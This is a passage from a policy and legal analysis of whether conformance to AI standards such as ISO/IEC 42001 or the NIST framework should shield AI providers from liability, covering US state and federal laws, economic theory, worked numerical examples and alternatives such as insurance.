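California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, generally require businesses to let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a human, Zweifel-Keegan explains. The regulations make an exception for a tool that a business uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exception isn't a defence to a discrimination claim, and it depends on the tool's results, so a certificate for the business's management system would not be enough to qualify.

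### Federal proposals in both directions

Members of Congress have proposed both reducing and increasing AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI in serving a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about the model and explain its limits, and reckless developers would get no protection. The protection would depend on this disclosure, not on conformance to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It would probably not cover the hiring tool, because recruiters are not usually licensed professionals.

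By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under a federal product liability law. That would settle nationwide the question that the *Garcia* case left open. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

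In an executive order of December 2025, the Trump administration criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It named the Colorado law again in a July 2026 proposal, about two months after the state had replaced that law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). If the federal government overrode state AI laws, companies could lose the defences in those laws along with the duties, while general negligence and discrimination law might well survive.

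In November, a White House task force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report serious security incidents. This account comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software vendor Emergent. Such a policy would protect companies for reporting incidents rather than for following a standard, and advice to agencies would not stop private lawsuits.

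### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Framework | Trigger | Protection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | NIST Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27000 series and others | A written programme that reasonably conforms | Affirmative defence to tort claims over data breaches | In force |
| Connecticut's cybersecurity law (2021) | Similar to Ohio's | A conforming programme and no gross negligence | No punitive damages | In force |
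| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024), presumption | For deployers, NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent; for providers, none | Meeting the act's duties | Presumption of reasonable care against the attorney general | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024), defence | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | Discovering and curing a violation, plus compliance | Affirmative defence against the attorney general | Replaced before it took effect |
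| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | None | A violation that the attorney general considers curable | 60 days to cure; no defence to other laws | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Texas chapter 552 (2025) | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework, for one route only | Discovering a violation through internal review | No liability to the attorney general under the act | In force |
| California SB 813 (2026) | Certification by private bodies, in the early draft | A certified model, in the early draft | Help in injury and property lawsuits, in the early draft | Enacted; check the final text for any protection |
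| California AB 1405 (2026) | None; concerns AI auditors | None | No defence in the original proposal | Enacted |
| RISE Act (federal bill, 2025) | None; requires disclosure | A professional uses the AI for a client | Immunity from some civil lawsuits | Apparently not passed |
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill, 2025) | None | Harm from a defective AI system | None; it would add liability | Apparently not passed |

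## Should conformance shield a provider from liability?

Conformance to ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework should not fully shield a provider from liability, because neither document limits how much harm an AI system may do. A narrower shield can still make sense where injured people rarely sue. The threat of liability then gives a provider little reason to be careful, so offering it protection for conforming may make it more careful. The same offer can make a provider less careful if injured people usually sue and win.

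The usual starting point in economics is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which appeared in a law journal in 1984. Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that a company facing only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise this total:

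x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The more a company spends on care, the lower the chance of an accident. Society's total cost is that spending plus the expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. A company that may escape a lawsuit, or could not pay for all the harm, spends too little on care because it doesn't expect to pay the full cost of an accident. A safety rule avoids this problem, but a regulator that can't see each company's risk has to set one rule for all of them.

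Shavell finds that combining a safety rule with liability usually works best, unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rule. In his numerical example, if there is no liability, the best rule requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best requirement falls to $70, because liability pushes most of them to spend more than that. A rule designed as a minimum can therefore be too weak to work alone, as it would have to if conformance fully shielded providers from liability.

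### The case for a shield

Supporters argue that a shield rewards companies for adopting standards the law does not require. Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, wants companies that volunteer for certification to receive some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Lawyers notice such offers, and Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, advise companies to follow the NIST framework or a similar one and document that they have.

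A liability shield also rewards companies that would have conformed without it. Research on older standards suggests that many such companies exist, because workplaces that sought safety certificates were already safer than others. A shield would not change how these companies behave, but people they injured would lose their claims.

Businesses most often argue that a liability shield would give them certainty. Crenshaw objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's promise of lenient enforcement gives companies "nothing concrete to plan against". A reader on Hyperdimensional quotes the policy writer Dean Ball as suggesting that meeting industry best practices should earn an "effective safe harbor from liability".

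Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give the strongest economic version of this argument. Courts make mistakes, so a company may have to pay damages even if its product is safe, and may therefore decide not to sell it. Suppose a new infusion pump would be worth $10 million to patients and hospitals but would earn its maker only $1 million. It has a 10% chance of an accident that does $40 million of harm, and no further precaution would help. If courts wrongly blame the maker 30% of the time, its expected liability is $1.2 million. That is more than the maker would earn, so it doesn't sell the pump, even though the benefits exceed the expected harm by $6 million.

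If a regulator had already found the design safe, limiting the maker's liability could bring the pump to market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would end liability completely if the regulator never mistakes an unsafe design for a safe one, or if even the unsafe designs are worth having. Otherwise they would only reduce the damages the maker pays. They suggest full protection might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes.

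An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't fit this theory well, because the auditor doesn't decide whether the product's design is safe. The theory also depends on the product benefiting society more than it benefits its maker. That is plausible for the pump, but most of the hiring tool's benefit goes to employers, who pay for it. A shield also gives companies certainty only if they can tell whether they qualify, which is hard with the NIST framework.

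The third argument for a shield is that juries judge with hindsight. A jury in a pump case sees only the one patient in 100,000 who received an overdose, so a precaution that looked marginal to the engineers may look obvious in court. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if courts sometimes misjudge care, companies may take too much of it to avoid being blamed by mistake. Excessive care is a real problem, but a shield based on a 2023 standard would also stop courts from considering what the industry has learned since. Courts can limit hindsight by relying on records made before the accident, such as a good risk register.

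Finally, a shield might spare judges and jurors technical disputes they are poorly equipped to settle. Shavell accepts that regulators may understand technical risks to health and the environment better than companies do. According to an article in Lawfare, lawsuits have an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in governing advanced AI, and regulation would probably be the better choice if only one of the two were possible.

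But a shield would replace one technical dispute with another. Experts would argue about whether the pump's maker had properly "considered" an impact assessment, instead of whether the pump needed a second check. Court review also costs less, according to Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). Courts examine a company's care only after someone is harmed, so they have fewer companies to examine and can look at each more closely. If 3 of 200 pump makers had accidents, courts would examine 3 companies, while certifiers would have to audit all 200.

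### The case against a shield

The most basic objection is that a good process can produce a harmful product. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, made a similar point about Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill on catastrophic harm. The bill would protect developers that published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Weil told Fortune (2026) that this was "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection and called the approach "pretty indefensible".

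ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than published reports, but it would fail the test in Logue (2010), *Coordinating Sanctions in Tort*. Logue argues that a safety rule should replace lawsuits only if it sets both an efficient minimum and an efficient maximum level of care, and an agency fully enforces it. If the rule sets only a minimum, or the agency only partly enforces it, lawsuits still have a role. Geistfeld (2023) asks whether a statute or regulation rests on a policy decision that is relevant to the lawsuit. For the hiring tool, ISO/IEC made no decision for a court to respect, because it left the provider to set the acceptable number of wrongful rejections.

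Defenders of a liability shield can answer that process standards seem to reduce some harms. In the best study of a similar standard, workplace injuries and illnesses fell by about a fifth after certification. That benefit might justify a modest reduction in damages, but it is a poor reason to deny compensation for the four-fifths of harms that remain.

Another objection is that companies will do no more than the standard requires. The newsletter Material Tech wrote that the shield in an early version of California's SB 813 "effectively removes the primary incentive" to make AI systems safe before release. This may overstate the role of liability, since hospitals can also refuse to buy a pump with a bad record. Job applicants have no such power over the hiring tool, because employers choose it.

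Critics also object that industry would write the rules that protect it. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) argues that AI engineers work for companies that put profit before safety, and that government sometimes gives in to industry. Sharma would license the engineers, have them write technical and ethical standards, and treat basic errors as malpractice. Companies would then lose control of the standards, though engineers would still depend on them for their salaries.

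OpenAI's support for SB 3444 seems to fit this worry. The company said the bill's approach reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also told Fortune that it had worked with legislators in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for violating them.

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813, while several AI safety groups supported it, according to *SB 813*, a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Standards also depend on knowledge that industry has. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" answerable for real-world results, according to the group's statement on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. Competition could improve the verifiers' tests, but a provider that can choose its verifier may well look for a lenient one. Factory auditors,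 for example, reported fewer violations when the supplier was paying them.

An industry-written standard is less worrying if providers who conform to it can still be held liable. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2005) shows that a minimum rule can correct a weak liability system without being very precise, because any level within a certain range works equally well. A committee can therefore set the minimum moderately too high or too low and the rule will still work. If conformance protected providers from liability, the committee's mistakes would also limit what courts could demand.

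The last objection is that a shield leaves victims with the loss. In October 2026 the privacy group EPIC made a related complaint that many of Colorado's draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Some proposals would instead expand liability. A Senate bill summarised by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg would let people sue AI developers over financial harm as well as physical injury, which could matter a great deal to rejected applicants.

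The reply is that lawsuits are a poor way to compensate victims. Shavell cites some estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. He concludes that if compensation were the only aim, abolishing liability and relying on insurance would be better. But shielding providers from liability does not by itself give victims insurance to replace the lawsuits.

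### A worked example

Suppose an AI system causes $10 million in expected harm if its provider takes no precautions. Conforming to a standard costs $1 million and reduces the expected harm to $4 million. A further measure costs another $1 million and reduces it to $1 million.

A provider that pays for all the harm faces a total cost of 10 if it does nothing, 5 if it only follows the standard and 3 if it also takes the second step, so it does both. Under a full shield, it pays 1 to follow the standard and owes nothing for the remaining harm. It therefore skips the second step, and the total cost to society is 5 instead of 3.

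Now suppose the provider expects to pay for only 15% of the harm, perhaps because most victims never learn what happened. Doing nothing costs it 1.5, meeting the standard costs 1.6 (1 plus 15% of 4), and taking both steps costs 2.15, so it does nothing. With a full shield, meeting the standard costs 1.0, so the provider adopts it and the harm falls from 10 to 4.

| Share of harm the provider expects to pay | Precautions without a shield | Precautions with a full shield | Uncompensated harm without a shield | Uncompensated harm with a full shield |
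|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 15% | None | Standard | 8.5 | 4 |
| 25% | Standard | Standard | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | Both | Standard | 0.5 | 4 |
| 100% | Both | Standard | 0 | 4 |

With these numbers, the shield makes the provider more careful only if the provider expects to pay for between 10% and about 17% of the harm. Below 10%, protection from lawsuits is worth less to the provider than the standard costs to adopt. Between 17% and 33%, the provider would have adopted the standard anyway, so the shield only reduces victims' compensation. Above 33%, the shield makes the provider less careful.

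A partial shield does better in some cases. Suppose conformance halves the damages. The further measure costs 1 and prevents 3 of harm, so a provider will take it if it expects to pay for more than a third of the remaining harm. A provider that would otherwise pay for all the harm now pays for 50% and still takes both steps, which cost it 2.5 in total, against 3 for the standard alone. A provider that would otherwise pay for 15% adopts the standard, because doing so now brings its total cost down to 1.3. But a provider that would otherwise pay for 50% now pays for 25% and drops the further measure, because its total is 2.25 with both steps and 2 with the standard alone. To choose the right discount, lawmakers would need to know roughly how often victims collect.

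They could also make the standard compulsory and keep full liability. The provider that expects to pay for 15% would then have to adopt the standard, and the one that expects to pay for everything would still take both steps. In theory, this is at least as good as the shield in every row of the table, but it is hard to enforce, as New York City's experience with hiring audits shows. A shield needs less enforcement because a provider that wants the protection has to produce the evidence itself.

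### What the example leaves out

The most important assumption is that the standard works. Under a full shield, the provider pays 1.0 whether the standard cuts the harm to 4 or leaves it at 10. A provider that otherwise expects to pay for 15% of the harm would adopt a useless standard as readily as a good one, and the useless one would leave society worse off by the cost of the paperwork. No study has measured how much ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework reduces harm from AI, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

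The example also leaves out how widely a provider sells its system. Suppose each unit is worth 4 to the customer. With both precautions, the full cost is 3, so each sale leaves society better off by 1. If the provider is shielded and takes only the precaution the standard requires, the full cost is 5, but the provider bears only 1 of it, so it will sell a unit at 3 even though society loses 1 on the sale.

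The example leaves out some factors that favour a shield. Legal fees and court mistakes make lawsuits more wasteful than they look here. The example also treats the provider as liable for all harm, whereas in a negligence case a provider that took both steps should owe nothing. Other omissions could favour either side. Customers and regulators may punish a careless provider without a lawsuit, and a provider may not know that its expected harm is 10, though a shield that required real testing could help it find out.

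### Comparing the designs

Legislators can choose among several kinds of protection, or require insurance instead:

| Design | Incentive to take care | Compensation | Cost of proof | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | None beyond the standard | None | Low if the standard is clear, high if it is vague | Easy, through loose limits or a narrow scope |
| Rebuttable presumption | Depends on how hard it is to rebut | Possible but harder to win | High for victims | Fairly easy |
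| No punitive damages | Mostly intact if victims often sue | Actual losses still covered | About the same as now | Moderate |
| No fines | Weak if victims rarely sue | Unchanged | Low for the company | Fairly easy |
| Conformance as evidence | Weak if victims rarely sue | Unchanged | High for both sides | Harder, because a court can look behind the certificate |
| Shield for tested outcomes | Strong up to the tested limit | None for harm within the limit | High before release, lower in court | Harder, but a company could manipulate the test |
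| Compulsory insurance, no shield | Strong if the insurer can observe care | Better if the provider is bankrupt | About the same as now | Moderate, since the insurer has money at stake |

**Full immunity** would be the worst design for people the hiring tool wrongly rejects. Even the retrained tool turned away 676 qualified people per 10,000 applications. If Congress gave immunity to every provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, none of those 676 could sue the provider, even if its own records showed that another round of retraining would have halved the number. A state immunity law would do less damage because it couldn't block federal discrimination claims.

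Exceptions can further weaken the conditions for immunity. SB 3444 would waive its safety protocol requirement if the developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" from a model it had already evaluated, according to PPC Land. A developer could release ten small updates, each close to the last, and end up with a very different system.

How much a rebuttable presumption protects a provider depends on the evidence needed to overcome it. The presumption offers little protection if any credible evidence of carelessness is enough, but it comes close to immunity if the law requires clear and convincing evidence. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a Washington bill, HB 2157, that would presume a company meets the bill's requirements if it follows the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The early version of SB 813 offered certified developers a presumption of reasonable care,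 but the official summary of the enacted law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), doesn't mention one.

A rejected applicant would struggle to rebut a presumption because the provider holds the error rates. A fair presumption would protect only providers that hand over their test results at the start of the case. According to Citizen Portal, a draft Ohio bill includes a presumption for developers who complete independent verification, which one witness compared to Underwriters Laboratories' product safety work. That comparison fits testing the hiring tool itself much better than auditing the provider's management system.

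**Protection from punitive damages** does less harm because victims can still recover their actual losses. US courts already tend to treat following industry standards as a sign of good faith, but Fryc lists cases in which manufacturers followed them and still faced punitive damages. One manufacturer resisted safer designs to save money, another knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn people, and a third knowingly endangered people. A statute that grants this protection should keep those exceptions.

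Even this protection can be a mistake if harm is hard to detect. Shavell shows that damages should exceed the harm if a company often escapes liability. If it pays in only 15% of cases, damages of about 6.7 times the harm would restore the right incentive. Little would change for the hiring tool, though, because Title VII allows punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

Protecting providers from fines would matter more to applicants. Most never discover an error, so a public authority that can demand records may be the only body able to act. If conformance prevented the authority from fining a provider, that provider could wrongly reject hundreds of people at almost no risk.

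**Treating conformance as evidence** is roughly the current law. It works reasonably well for the pump, because a hospital will usually investigate an overdose and the patient has a strong reason to sue. It does little for an applicant who is automatically rejected and never learns that the tool missed their nursing licence. A shield would not help that applicant much either, and compulsory testing and disclosure would do more. If the provider expects to pay for only 2% of the harm, protection from lawsuits is worth less to it than the cost of conforming.

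### A shield for results

A shield could depend on how the system performs instead of how the company is organised. Suppose the law in the worked example protects a provider only if it reduces harm to 1, which takes both steps. Without the shield, the provider that expects to pay for 30% of the harm would stop at the standard, at a cost of 2.2. With the shield, taking both steps costs it 2.0, so it takes both. Providers facing stronger liability take both steps anyway. In this example, the shield never makes a provider less careful, but it doesn't change the behaviour of the provider that expects to pay for 15% of the harm, which still prefers to take no precautions and pay 1.5.

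Current proposals only partly follow this idea. SB 813, as amended in June 2026, distinguished between a minimum standard based on legal compliance and an advanced standard that required "demonstrable outcomes". According to Fryc, bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability claims if they test their systems in line with industry best practices and send the state attorney general a data sheet. The data sheet includes adversarial testing results, but Fryc mentions no minimum score. A developer might therefore qualify by reporting a bad result along with the steps it took in response.

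The law could require that the hiring tool wrongly reject no more qualified people in either group than recruiters do without it. The retrained tool would pass because it makes fewer of these errors in both groups. The 676 people wrongly rejected would have no claim against the provider, which is hard on them, but recruiters working alone would have wrongly rejected 780. The provider would also have a good reason to keep measuring these errors.

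The protection would have to apply separately to each kind of job and each period. After the nursing college renamed its diploma, the tool's overall results still looked fine, so a shield based on the annual average would have protected the provider despite the failure in nursing. A better shield would lapse for nursing posts until the provider fixed the fault, and the 64 people rejected because of the renaming would keep whatever claims they had.

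An outcome test is harder to game than a management audit, but a provider could still submit one version of the tool and sell another, or choose a panel whose views on who is qualified favor the tool. The tester should therefore choose the applications and the panel, and test the version that customers use. This would be expensive, since the original test took 500 hours of reading, and a small provider might reasonably prefer to go without the liability shield.

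### Insurance as an alternative

Compulsory liability insurance addresses the risk that a provider may be unable to pay, which none of the shields can do. A start-up with $1 million in assets has little more to lose from causing $20 million of harm than from causing $1 million. If it must have $20 million of cover to sell its system, injured people can collect, and the insurer has a reason to care about the risk.

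Whether the provider also becomes more careful depends on what the insurer can see. In the worked example, an insurer that expected to pay for all the harm would charge at least 4 if the provider met only the standard, and 1 if it took both steps. The provider would therefore spend 1 on the second step to save 3 on its premium. But the provider conforms to the standard either way, so an insurer that looked only at the certificate would charge the same premium in both cases. It would need error rates or other results to tell whether the provider had taken the second step.

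Shavell explains that insurers who can't observe care usually leave part of the risk with the customer. If the policy covered 60% of each claim, the provider would bear the other 40%, which is more than a third, so the further measure would still be worth taking. The law would then have to ensure that the provider could pay its 40%, perhaps by requiring it to hold minimum assets.

Insurance gives providers much less reason to prevent harm that nobody reports. If victims recover only 15% of their losses, a fair premium is 1.5 with no precautions and 0.6 with the standard. The provider would spend 1 to save 0.9, so it would not adopt the standard. The same is true of the hiring tool, whose provider could buy cheap insurance because rejected applicants so rarely find out why they were rejected.

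A no-fault scheme could reach more of those people. The provider would test the tool regularly, contact everyone the tool had wrongly rejected and pay each a fixed sum without a lawsuit. In return, applicants who accepted the money would give up their claims against the provider. Paying the 676 people $500 each would cost $338,000 per 10,000 applications, or about $34 per application. The provider probably couldn't afford that for long unless employers paid more for the tool, but it would have a strong reason to find the next improvement.
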